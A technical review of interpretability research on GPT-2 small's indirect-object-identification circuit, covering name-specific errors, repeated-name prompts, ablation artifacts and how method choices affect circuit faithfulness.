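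Names also have associations. *You are grounded!*, a 2020 paper on name artifacts, found that "Hillary" and "Bernie" were among the easiest names to predict from text GPT-2 small had generated about them. Later heads could therefore respond to a name's associations as well as to the fact that it is a name.

### The names that GPT-2 small gets wrong

The most direct evidence on individual names comes from *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2024. The post tested GPT-2 small on every BABA prompt that can be made from the original templates, names, places and objects, about nine million prompts. The model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object on 1.348% of them.

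The author then searched for names with unusually low logit differences and found a cluster in which Lisa is the subject. The last column of the table estimates how often the model is wrong, assuming the logit differences follow a bell curve.

| Indirect object, with Lisa as subject | Mean logit difference | Standard deviation | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katie | 0.02 | 1.19 | 49% |
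| Alicia | 0.20 | 1.07 | 43% |
| Michelle | 0.21 | 0.94 | 41% |
| Samantha | 0.23 | 1.11 | 42% |
| Lindsay | 0.28 | 0.94 | 38% |
| Everyone except Katie | 1.82 | 1.35 | 9% |

By this estimate, GPT-2 gets about nine in ten Lisa prompts right, so the post's summary that it "does not do IOI" for Lisa is too strong. Lisa prompts make up about 1% of all prompts and perhaps 7% of the errors, so most errors involve other subjects.

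Lisa seems to have some effect on its own, since the mean of 1.82 is about half of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured across all names and both orders. The further drop with Katie could come from the pairing, or Katie could be a difficult indirect object with any subject. The fixed bias is unlikely to fully explain Lisa's effect, because the search did not single out John, which also has a large bias.

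The sentence around the names also matters. With Lisa and Katie in BABA order, only the template, place and object can vary, yet the standard deviation is still 1.19. GPT-2 small therefore answers correctly in some of these sentences and incorrectly in others.

All six names in the table are usually women's names. If GPT-2 small represents "Lisa" and "Katie" by similar vectors, a token signal that lowers attention to "Lisa" might also lower attention to "Katie". This is a guess, because the post covers the model's answers and not its attention heads.

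GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the next two models in size, had far lower error rates (0.044% and 0.064%), and the author found no obvious cluster of names in either. The difficulty with Lisa may be specific to GPT-2 small.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

The published circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the errors GPT-2 small makes on Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, though it would reproduce all of them if it fully described the model. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gives the right answer in the other 84.8% of these cases.

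Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits found by EAP-IG and two other automatic methods, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's output, while Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit chose the same name as the model. Resample ablation replaces a removed output with its value on one other prompt rather than with an average.

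| Circuit | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resample ablation | Model wrong, resample ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The model's errors might be hard for the circuit to match just because the two names have similar logits. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with prompts that the model answered correctly and where the logits were about equally far apart. With mean ablation, the published circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors.

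The rarity of errors only partly explains why the circuit matches so few of them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit matched 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads to add to the published circuit so that it would reproduce more errors. They searched 60,000 prompts containing 640 errors, and split the prompts so that no pair of names appeared in both the training and validation sets. An extension that worked only for particular pairs would therefore have done badly in validation.

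There were 3,574 possible additions, each a head at one token position. The search used gradients to find promising ones, tested them individually and in groups, and kept those that improved this score:

score = error agreement − 8 · max(0, loss of correct agreement − 0.005) − λ · number of added outputs

The second term penalises an extension that lowers agreement on correct prompts by more than half a percentage point. The third penalises large extensions, with λ set to 0.0005 or 0.002.

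The final extension has 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, a gain of 137 errors. But its agreement with the model on correct prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points, a loss of 106 correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 points.

Random extensions of 63 heads in similar positions worked less well, matching between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors. Adding a constant to the subject's logit, with the same loss of correct answers, matched only 20.4%. The extension also improved agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct prompts, so its benefit is not specific to mean ablation.

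### Courtney for Sara, and Vanessa for Katie

Zhang and colleagues traced how the added heads produce the 137 newly matched errors, and illustrate two routes.

In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model predicts "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The added heads bring in information about the object, which changes how the S-inhibition heads process the repeated name. Their altered output makes the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy her name. Zhang and colleagues reproduced 120 of the 137 errors by inserting only this altered S-inhibition signal into the published circuit.

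To test the role of the object, they gave the added heads information from a prompt with "snack" in place of the original object, and kept the names and the rest of the computation the same. The extended circuit then gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed removed 68 of these corrections, so most of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads.

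The second route makes the model answer "Vanessa" instead of "Katie". The added heads here are five from the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10), which act at the indirect object. Together with later MLPs, they change the keys that the name movers use to find "Katie". A name mover then retrieves "Katie" less strongly, while a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly.

Inserting the altered keys at the indirect object reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting them elsewhere reproduced none. The two routes reproduced some of the same errors, since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137.

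Wang and colleagues did not investigate these keys because they expected a name so early in the sentence to contain little task-specific information. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in the published circuit, but only at S2. A list of heads without token positions would therefore miss part of the difference.

The second route is the closest to an effect of the name itself. The keys at "Katie" can depend only on that name and the words before it, which include the subject's name in BABA prompts but not in ABBA prompts. The object comes later in both orders, so it cannot affect the keys.

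Changing only the information about the object corrected 107 of the 137 errors, so most of them are not due to names alone. The names may bring the two logits close together, and the object may then determine which is higher. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether errors are concentrated in particular names, templates or name orders. The four names in their two examples are all usually women's names, like Lisa and Katie, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

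### Why one experiment found only 79.7% accuracy

The object had an even larger effect in another experiment. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with 29 first names, eight objects, eight places and four templates. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" as the object, but on only 19 of the other 255. Accuracy on each template was within four percentage points of the overall 79.7%.

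This accuracy isn't comparable with the usual 99% because Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write a continuation and counted it as correct only if the first word was the indirect object's name. By the usual measure, a prompt can count as correct even when the model's first choice is "the" or "them".

This could also explain most of the failures with "the keys". After "gave the keys to", "the" is a natural next word, as in "the keys to the car". The model might therefore give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one and still fail. Comparing the two names' logits on the same prompts would show how often this happened.

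Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish failures from successes. The strongest, feature 17,491, is labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on the 45 prompts with "the keys" and almost inactive on the rest. One possible explanation is that the model confuses household keys with encryption keys, which interferes with the task.

However, removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the 45 prompts, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. Across five random versions of the prompt set, the failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 was the strongest in only one version.

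A simple classifier predicted failure about equally well from the raw residual stream (0.929) as from the 100 strongest features (0.927), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But much of what it detected was probably the word "keys". After Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts containing that word, only five features still differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146.

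### Where the published circuit departs most from the model

The published circuit can also be wrong when the model is right. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the prompts on which the two differ most. They compared the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the two names, using the KL divergence:

divergence = Σ_w p_model(w) · log(p_model(w) / p_circuit(w))

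The divergence is zero if the circuit and the model give identical probabilities. It is large if the circuit gives a very low probability to a word that is likely under the model. The researchers used resample ablation on a million pairs, each consisting of an IOI prompt and a replacement prompt with three names.

When both prompts had the same place and object, the average divergence was 0.59. The ten worst pairs listed had divergences between 5.60 and 7.07. In all ten, the model's top prediction was the indirect object, while the circuit's was the subject.

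All ten prompts use the template "had a lot of fun at", and Rachel is the subject in four. With about 100 names to choose from, we would expect Rachel to be the subject in about one prompt in a hundred. Seven of the ten also have a kiss or a necklace as the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. They support this by grouping all the prompts by object and place, but don't group them by name.

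The replacement prompts probably contributed too. In four of the ten pairs, the replacement prompt repeats one of the original's two names, such as "Jacob" or "Rachel". With three names drawn at random from 100, this should happen about 6% of the time. The ablated heads could then bring in the wrong name from the replacement prompt, or in one case the right name in the giver's place.

A second list, drawn from pairs whose places and objects could differ, gives weaker evidence. All ten prompts have a woman as the indirect object and a man as the subject, but the replacement prompts contain only names that are usually men's, so the pattern may come from that contrast. The printed divergences also look unreliable, because in two cases the circuit's first choice is the right name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

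### Telling a name effect from a pairing with a template

Rachel appears in four of the ten worst prompts. The name may cause problems in general, or only in the "had a lot of fun" template. The template clearly matters, since all ten prompts use it even though their names differ. But a list of the worst cases can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out the prompts where Rachel caused no trouble.

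To separate these effects, one could split the logit difference for each name order into parts:

logit difference = average + subject + indirect object + template + pairings + remainder

The subject term for Lisa is how far prompts with Lisa as the subject fall below the average over all indirect objects and templates. The name–template effect is what remains in one template after subtracting the separate effects of Lisa and that template. The effect of pairing Lisa with Katie is calculated the same way. The nine million BABA prompts contain every combination needed for this calculation, and repeating it on ABBA prompts would show whether Lisa is difficult in both orders.

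This would measure how names affect the model's answers, but not whether they change its circuit. To test that, researchers could trace the circuit on prompts with Lisa and Katie, and on otherwise identical prompts that replace Katie with an easier indirect object. If the same connections contributed less with Katie, the names would only be affecting the circuit's strength. If other heads or signals appeared in several templates, the names would be changing the circuit itself.

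## What happens when both names are repeated?

When a prompt repeats both names, GPT-2 small still favors the right one on average, but less strongly than usual. The three-step rule can't explain this because it doesn't determine an answer for such prompts. The published circuit doesn't explain it either. When tested on its own, the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, because the test removes most of the evidence that the indirect object's name is also repeated. Restoring that evidence brings the circuit's 26 heads much closer to the full model when the indirect object appears three times, but only slightly closer when it appears twice.

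### A rule with no name left over

Suppose we add three words to the usual sentence: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy. John gave …". John is still the giver, so the right answer is still "Mary". But each name now occurs twice, so the rule discards both and leaves no name to output.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) calls these prompts DoubleIO because the indirect object appears twice before the end. Its TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. IO1, IO2 and IO3 are the first, second and third mentions of Mary.

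Nainani and colleagues expected the rule to pick John on TripleIO prompts, because Mary is the most repeated name in them. But the rule as Wang and colleagues wrote it discards any repeated name, however often it occurs, so it also selects neither name on TripleIO prompts. If a model followed the rule exactly, its logit difference should average about zero.

### One more Mary or one more John

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to write the first prompts of this kind, which were meant to make the model fail. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired", into their usual templates. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the subject's name instead, so that John occurred three times and Mary once.

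| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the indirect object | Wrong name preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence does no harm by itself. The inserted sentences differ only in the name, so the drop to 1.23 must come from repeating Mary. This supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repeated names.

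But the drop is smaller than the rule implies. A model with no basis for choosing would rank the wrong name higher on about half of the prompts, and GPT-2 small did so on fewer than a quarter. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they did not determine the mechanism. Neither their ordinary prompts nor their three-name reference prompts repeat the indirect object, so their analysis of the circuit did not cover this case.

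### The circuit does better than the model

Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives the average logit differences.

| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's TripleIO score is close to the 1.23 in the previous table only by coincidence. Those earlier prompts mention the indirect object only twice, so they are more comparable to DoubleIO, where the model scores 2.118. How much a second "Mary" hurts performance therefore seems to depend on the templates and the inserted sentence.

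According to Nainani and colleagues, the model prefers the right name on DoubleIO prompts about 89% of the time. This doesn't appear to be a count of prompts. They derive it from the average logit difference, which they give as 2.138 in the text and 2.118 in the table, and both values convert to the same probability:

1 / (1 + e^−2.118) ≈ 0.89

The 89% is the probability of "Mary" on a prompt with exactly the average logit difference, if "Mary" and "John" were the only possible next words. It can differ from the share of prompts on which the model prefers the right name. The same formula gives 97% for Wang and colleagues' ordinary prompts, where the actual share is 99.3%, and 77% for their prompts with an extra "Mary", where it is 76.6%. The 89% is therefore an estimate that may be roughly right.

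A faithfulness of 2.586 means the circuit does the task better than the model. Since a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, including what it does badly, a score far above 1 is as much a failure as one far below it. Between ordinary and TripleIO prompts, the model's logit difference falls by 2.257 while the circuit's rises by 0.055, so the circuit explains none of the fall. Between ordinary and DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference falls by 1.366 and the circuit's by 0.397, so the circuit explains about 29% of the fall.

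### S2 Hacking

The circuit scores too high because of how the test uses ablation. In the published circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads work only at S2, the second "John", which is the only repeated name in an ordinary prompt. On a DoubleIO prompt, these heads can also detect a repeat at the second "Mary", but the test replaces their output there with an average. The rest of the circuit then receives strong evidence of repetition for only one name, always the one it should avoid. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking.

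To follow it through the circuit, they computed a ratio for each head:

confidence ratio = attention that helps the right answer / attention that helps the wrong answer

For an S-inhibition head, the ratio is the attention from the final "to" to the second "John", divided by the attention from "to" to the second "Mary". For a duplicate token head, it is the attention from the second "John" to the first, divided by the attention from the second "Mary" to the first. The ratio for an induction head is similar, but uses attention to the token after each name's first mention.

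The effect then develops as follows:

1. The test cuts the paths that start at the second "Mary" and run through the duplicate token and induction heads. It leaves the corresponding paths from the second "John".
2. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, has a ratio close to 1 in the full model. In the circuit, the ratio is well above 1.
3. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same way.
4. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model. In the circuit, it puts more than twice as much on "John" as on "Mary".
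5. The name movers therefore receive a clearer signal to avoid John, and they copy "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues describe the effect as starting at head 3.0, but the loss of information probably starts earlier. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 have ratios close to 1 in both the circuit and the model. Ablating other heads cannot change where these two attend, because they are in the first layer and read only the embeddings. The test can still remove what they write at the second "Mary". Among the heads that detect repeats, 3.0 is just the earliest one whose attention can change under ablation.

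S2 Hacking doesn't affect every head that distinguishes the two names:

| Heads | Full model | Published circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 | About equal | More on John |
| 8.6 | About equal | More than twice as much on John |
| 7.3, 7.9 | Much more on John | Even more on John |
| 8.10 | More on John | About the same as in the model |
| 6.9 | Much more on John | Much more on John |
| 5.8 | More on Mary | More on Mary |

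Three S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) and one induction head (6.9) help explain why the full model usually gets DoubleIO prompts right. All four attend more to the repeat of John even without ablation, but the ratios do not show why.

S2 Hacking also explains how the circuit's heads can appear to behave normally while the circuit's score is misleading. Within the circuit, most heads' attention to their usual token stayed within 0.05 of its value on ordinary prompts. Several heads, especially the name movers, changed more in the full model. A researcher who looked only at attention inside the circuit might conclude that DoubleIO prompts hardly affect the mechanism.

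### The same heads with more inputs

To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. They measured each head's effect separately for each token where the relevant information could enter the circuit. Otherwise, the effects of the two repeated names could have cancelled out.

Working backwards from the logits, they found the same name movers as on ordinary prompts and no new ones. The same four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The heads that most affected what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" were also similar.

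Replacing the information those heads sent from the second "John" lowered the logit difference, while replacing what they sent from the second "Mary" raised it. We would expect this if the circuit treats both names as repeats, since information about the repeat of Mary makes the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the right answer. S2 Hacking can't have produced this result, because path patching started from the full model, with the paths from both names intact.

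The reuse of these heads is not very surprising, because some of them detect repeats in any text and so would be expected to detect a second "Mary". Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token.

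Nainani and colleagues count 110 edges in the published circuit. For IO2, they added two edges for each of the three duplicate token heads and two for each of the two previous token heads, 10 in total. For TripleIO, they added another 10 for IO3.

| Prompts | Heads | Edges | New circuit's logit difference | Divided by the model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 26 | 110 | 3.119 (published circuit) | 0.895 |
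| DoubleIO | 26 | 120 | 1.621 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 26 | 130 | 0.974 | 0.794 |

For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues give a ratio of 0.79 in their text but 0.778 in their table. Dividing 0.974 by 1.227 gives 0.794, which agrees with the text.

Adding the edges makes the circuit worse at the task. Its logit difference falls from 2.722 to 1.621 on DoubleIO prompts and from 3.174 to 0.974 on TripleIO prompts. But the edges bring the circuit closer to the model, because the model does worse when Mary is repeated.

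The improvement is large only on TripleIO prompts, where the published circuit scored 1.947 above the model and the new one scores 0.253 below it. On DoubleIO prompts, the error shrinks only from 0.604 above the model's score to 0.497 below it. The new circuits also recover a smaller share of the model's score than the published circuit does on ordinary prompts, so they are probably missing something that helps the model choose Mary.

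The scores are also weaker evidence because Nainani and colleagues chose the edges after restoring paths from different tokens and comparing the results with the model's score. On DoubleIO prompts, restoring only the paths from IO1 made little difference, while restoring those from other tokens lowered the score further. The paths from IO2 gave the closest match, so the match is partly a result of selection. The path patching results are stronger evidence for these edges because they show directly that information from IO2 affects the model's answer.

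### How the circuit could weigh the repeats

A rough calculation shows how the same heads could produce a gradual decline. Suppose that the S-inhibition heads divide their attention among the repeated mentions and that the second "John" gets r times as much as each extra "Mary". With n extra mentions of Mary, John's share is r/(r + n) and Mary's is n/(r + n). If equal shares push equally hard against the two names, the usual logit difference shrinks in proportion to the difference between the shares:

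logit difference ≈ 3.484 · (r − n) / (r + n)

The model's score of 2.118 on DoubleIO prompts gives r ≈ 4.1. For TripleIO, the formula then gives 3.484 × 2.1/6.1 ≈ 1.20, close to the measured 1.227. A constant loss for each extra "Mary" would fit less well, giving a TripleIO score of about 0.75. The formula also implies that an extra "John" has no effect, and in Wang and colleagues' control it had very little.

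The calculation fits one number and makes one good prediction, so the close match could easily be luck. The value of r also varies across prompts, and is only about 2 for Wang and colleagues' prompts with an extra "Mary". The calculation also ignores large differences between the heads. Head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly, while 7.3 and 7.9 put most of theirs on John.

Still, a weighting of this kind would fit the output of the S-inhibition heads. On ordinary prompts, most of the information about name order at END lies along one direction, with opposite signs for the two orders. On a DoubleIO prompt, the repeats of John and Mary point back to different positions among the first two names. If a head copied both position signals, they would partly cancel, and the name movers would get a weaker version of the usual signal. Under the three-step rule, they would get an empty list instead.

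Researchers could check this by measuring the residual stream at END along the name-order direction found by Makelov and colleagues. On DoubleIO prompts, the value should lie between the usual ABBA and BABA values, but closer to the value for the prompt's name order. On TripleIO prompts, it should be closer to the middle.

### Better answers when Mary comes first

The order of the first two names has a large effect on DoubleIO prompts. Nainani and colleagues split the logit differences by which name came first:

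| Order of all the names | Full model | DoubleIO circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John, Mary, John | 2.829 | 2.485 |
| John, Mary, Mary, John | 1.199 | 0.927 |

The model scores 1.630 higher when the indirect object comes first, and the new circuit scores 1.558 higher. The circuit reproduces almost all of the order effect, which is better evidence for the circuit than the overall ratio of 0.765. On ordinary prompts, the model seems to do slightly better when the indirect object comes second, judging by the accuracies Rai and colleagues measured.

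Nainani and colleagues suggest that the difference on DoubleIO prompts comes from head 2.2, one of the two previous token heads. This head attends from the token after a name back to the name. Its attention averaged about 0.57 to the first name and about 0.27 to the second, regardless of which person was named first. They describe this as a "first come, first serve" mechanism and call the head a key decision point.

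The evidence for this role is correlational. Head 2.2's attention and the model's answer both change with name order, but so do other things. In the usual templates, the token after the first name is "and", while the token after the second is a word like "went". The head might attend more strongly from "and" than from "went", regardless of which name came first. Fewer tokens also precede "and", so the head's attention is split among fewer of them.

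A bigger problem is that head 2.2's preference for the first name seems to predict the opposite of the observed result. Previous token heads help the induction heads detect when a name is repeated. If head 2.2 does this better for the first name, putting Mary first should make her repeat easier to detect. The S-inhibition heads should then steer attention away from her more strongly, and the model should do worse, but it does much better. Either something else outweighs the effect of head 2.2, or the circuit uses that head's output differently on these prompts.

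Nainani and colleagues' appendices also describe the head in two ways. In one description, it attends more to the subject than to the indirect object "regardless", in both the circuit and the full model. In the other, it is the decision point that responds to whichever name came first. Both could be true of the measured averages if most of the prompts behind the first description named the subject first. With an even mix of orders, the head's preferences for the subject and for the indirect object should roughly cancel.

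Distance might explain the order effect better. In the store sentence, naming Mary first instead of John increases the gap between the two "Mary"s from 6 tokens to 8 and reduces the gap between the two "John"s from 12 to 10. Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 attends to repeats over a short range in ordinary text, so naming Mary first might make the repeat of John easier to detect and the repeat of Mary harder.

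This would predict the right direction, but there is some evidence against it. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, changing the distance between repeats in ordinary IOI prompts hardly affected the signal from layers 5 and 6. Ordinary prompts don't have two competing repeats, though, and distance could still affect which of the two gets more attention.

Another possibility is that the model partly continues an alternating list. The next name in the pattern "Mary, John, Mary, John" would be "Mary", while "John, Mary, Mary, John" doesn't alternate. GPT-2 small can complete repeated lists of names, though Rai and colleagues found that it uses a largely different circuit for this.

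These explanations need different tests. Adding words between the repeats would change the distances without changing the order. Keeping the prompt fixed but giving head 2.2 its attention weights from the opposite order would test that head's role directly. If the order effect stayed the same, head 2.2 would not be the decision point.

### Did the circuit generalise, or was the rule wrong?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. They base this partly on the published circuit's high scores and partly on the reuse of its heads. The scores are poor evidence, because S2 Hacking explains them and has no counterpart in the full model. The reuse of heads is much better evidence, at least for the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repeats. The backup name movers are harder to judge, because they take over the copying only after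 the name movers have been removed.

Most of the heads also keep the functions that Wang and colleagues described. Duplicate token heads still detect repeats, and name movers still copy names. The main correction is that the S-inhibition heads can inhibit attention to either name, so Nainani and colleagues call them "Inhibition heads".

The three-step rule does worse. It correctly implies that repeating Mary should hurt the model, but GPT-2 small can't be choosing by discarding every name that occurs more than once. Several other rules give the same answer as this one on ordinary prompts. The table compares the rules' predictions for the prompts in this section. A dash means the rule gives no answer.

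| Rule | Ordinary | Extra John | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discard every repeated name | Mary | Mary | — | — |
| Discard the most frequent name | Mary | Mary | — | John |
| Discard the most recent name | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Weigh the repeats, with the latest counting most | Mary | Mary | Mary, less strongly | Mary, even less strongly |
| GPT-2 small on average | Mary | Mary | Mary, less strongly | Mary, even less strongly |

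Discarding the most recent name always gives the right answer here, but it doesn't explain why extra mentions of Mary weaken the model's preference. A rule that weighs the repeats does explain this, although it was devised after the results were known. It also doesn't include name order, which would have to affect the weights.

In all these prompts, the last person named is also the giver, so they can't show whether the circuit gives more weight to John because he was named most recently or because he is the subject of the last clause. A sentence ending "John, who was with Mary, gave a drink to" would separate these explanations. If recency matters, heads such as 7.3 and 7.9 should attend more to the last "Mary", and the model should often answer "John". If the heads track the giver, they should still attend mainly to "John".

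Whether the circuit itself generalises depends on whether its definition includes token positions. Wang and colleagues specified each head together with the token where it acts. Under this definition, the published circuit fails on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts because it omits what the heads do at the extra mentions of Mary. If we ignore positions, most or all of the added edges are no longer new, since they repeat connections the circuit already has at other tokens.

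This fits Rai and colleagues' result that a circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts also works under direct ablation on filler prompts, which repeat both names. Their circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so they can detect the second "Mary" without 10 extra edges.

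## How much of the variation comes from the method?

Much of the variation in individual connections comes from the methods, but the difference between ABBA and BABA prompts probably doesn't. Changing only the random seed of a search can replace most of a circuit's edges, and changing the type of ablation can raise the published circuit's score from 87% to well over 100%. But the effect of name order appears with several methods that have unrelated weaknesses. The evidence about particular names is weaker because much of it comes from individual prompts, where the methods are least stable.

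Errors can go in both directions. A method can make one process look like two, or two processes look like one.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues kept the published circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. The table shows how each change affected the circuit's faithfulness, starting from Wang and colleagues' test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
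| Use one three-name prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Ablating individual connections while keeping the token positions gave a median score well over 100%. The result is worrying because this test best matches the published diagram, which consists of connections between heads at particular tokens.

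The results in the second and fourth rows may have the same cause. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in those prompts, which could interfere with the answer. Using a single prompt is the extreme case.

The effect in the last row comes from arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3 = 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (200% + 80%)/2 = 140%. The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, yet its percentage error is five times as large on the first. The wide spread in faithfulness between individual prompts is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small processes them differently.

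These results mainly undermine comparisons between scores from different papers, and are less of a problem when only the prompts change. With the heads and the type of ablation fixed, Miller and colleagues found consistently higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, whichever way they averaged. This gap is harder to attribute to the test itself, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because the published circuit might just omit more of what the model uses on ABBA prompts.

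Some choices of method have no correct answer. Replacing the outputs of removed components with their averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass the test without the components that work this out. Setting the outputs to zero removes that information, so the circuit needs those components too. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Two wordings could have the same circuit for choosing between Mary and John but different circuits for deciding that a name comes next. This might explain some of the differences in circuit size that Franco and colleagues found between wordings, because ACC++ doesn't use reference prompts, which would preserve the information that IOI prompts share.

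### Finding the circuit again on new prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it changes from sample to sample. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small with IOI prompts. The bootstrap samples in the table are 100 sets of prompts, each drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the same original prompts.

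| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard similarity | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap sample | 0.67 | 11% |
| New set of prompts | 0.88 | 3% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% |

The bootstrap circuits are the least stable, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new sets of the same size. The bootstrap row probably comes from smaller circuits. Its error rate and KL divergence match those of a 20-edge circuit from another of their experiments, while the other two rows have much higher divergences. If each bootstrap circuit has 20 edges, a similarity of 0.67 means that two of them typically share 16.

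In the last two rows, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuit no more than drawing new ones did. This agrees with the results of Franco and colleagues, who found no clusters based on wording.

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. The next table compares the resulting circuits with the median circuit, which has 20 edges. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the published similarities.

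| Method | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Answer differs from the model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG, default settings | 20 | 20 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, median score over prompts | 20 | 20 | 11% |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 20 | 20 | 12% |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| EAP-IG on activations instead of inputs | 5 | 1 | 10% |

Changing several of the settings made no difference, but after a switch from inputs to activations, the circuits had only one edge in common. The five-edge circuit still matched the model's answers as often as the other circuits did. An error rate of about 10% is therefore weak evidence of which edges the model uses.

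Some of the variation is real. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect by exact patching instead of estimating it from gradients, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the mean. An edge would vary this much if its effect were three times as large on half of the prompts as on the other half. The variation could therefore be a split by name order, or it could be a smooth spread across names and wordings.

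With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise:

relative error of the average = (standard deviation / mean) / √(number of prompts)

If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and 100% with one. Edges close to the cut-off can then easily enter or leave the circuit. Jaccard similarity counts weak and strong edges equally, so the instability it measures may come mostly from these edges.

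This makes it risky to claim that a particular edge belongs to the ABBA circuit but not the BABA circuit, or to interpret a small difference in overlap. The clusters are less in doubt, because random noise should blur groups of prompts rather than sort them by name order. Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and its variants, so their numbers don't measure the stability of ACC++, although ACC++ also uses a cut-off.

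### Circuits with almost no edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that do the same task. They used DiscoGP, which trains an on/off switch for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and sets the inactive edges to zero. The training rewards choosing few edges, getting the right answer when only those edges are active, and failing when only the remaining edges are active. For the second search, they added a penalty for choosing the same edges again.

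The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

The two circuits overlapped by 64.2% at the level of heads and MLPs. Each included around 70% of the model's components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the shared heads are weak evidence of reuse.

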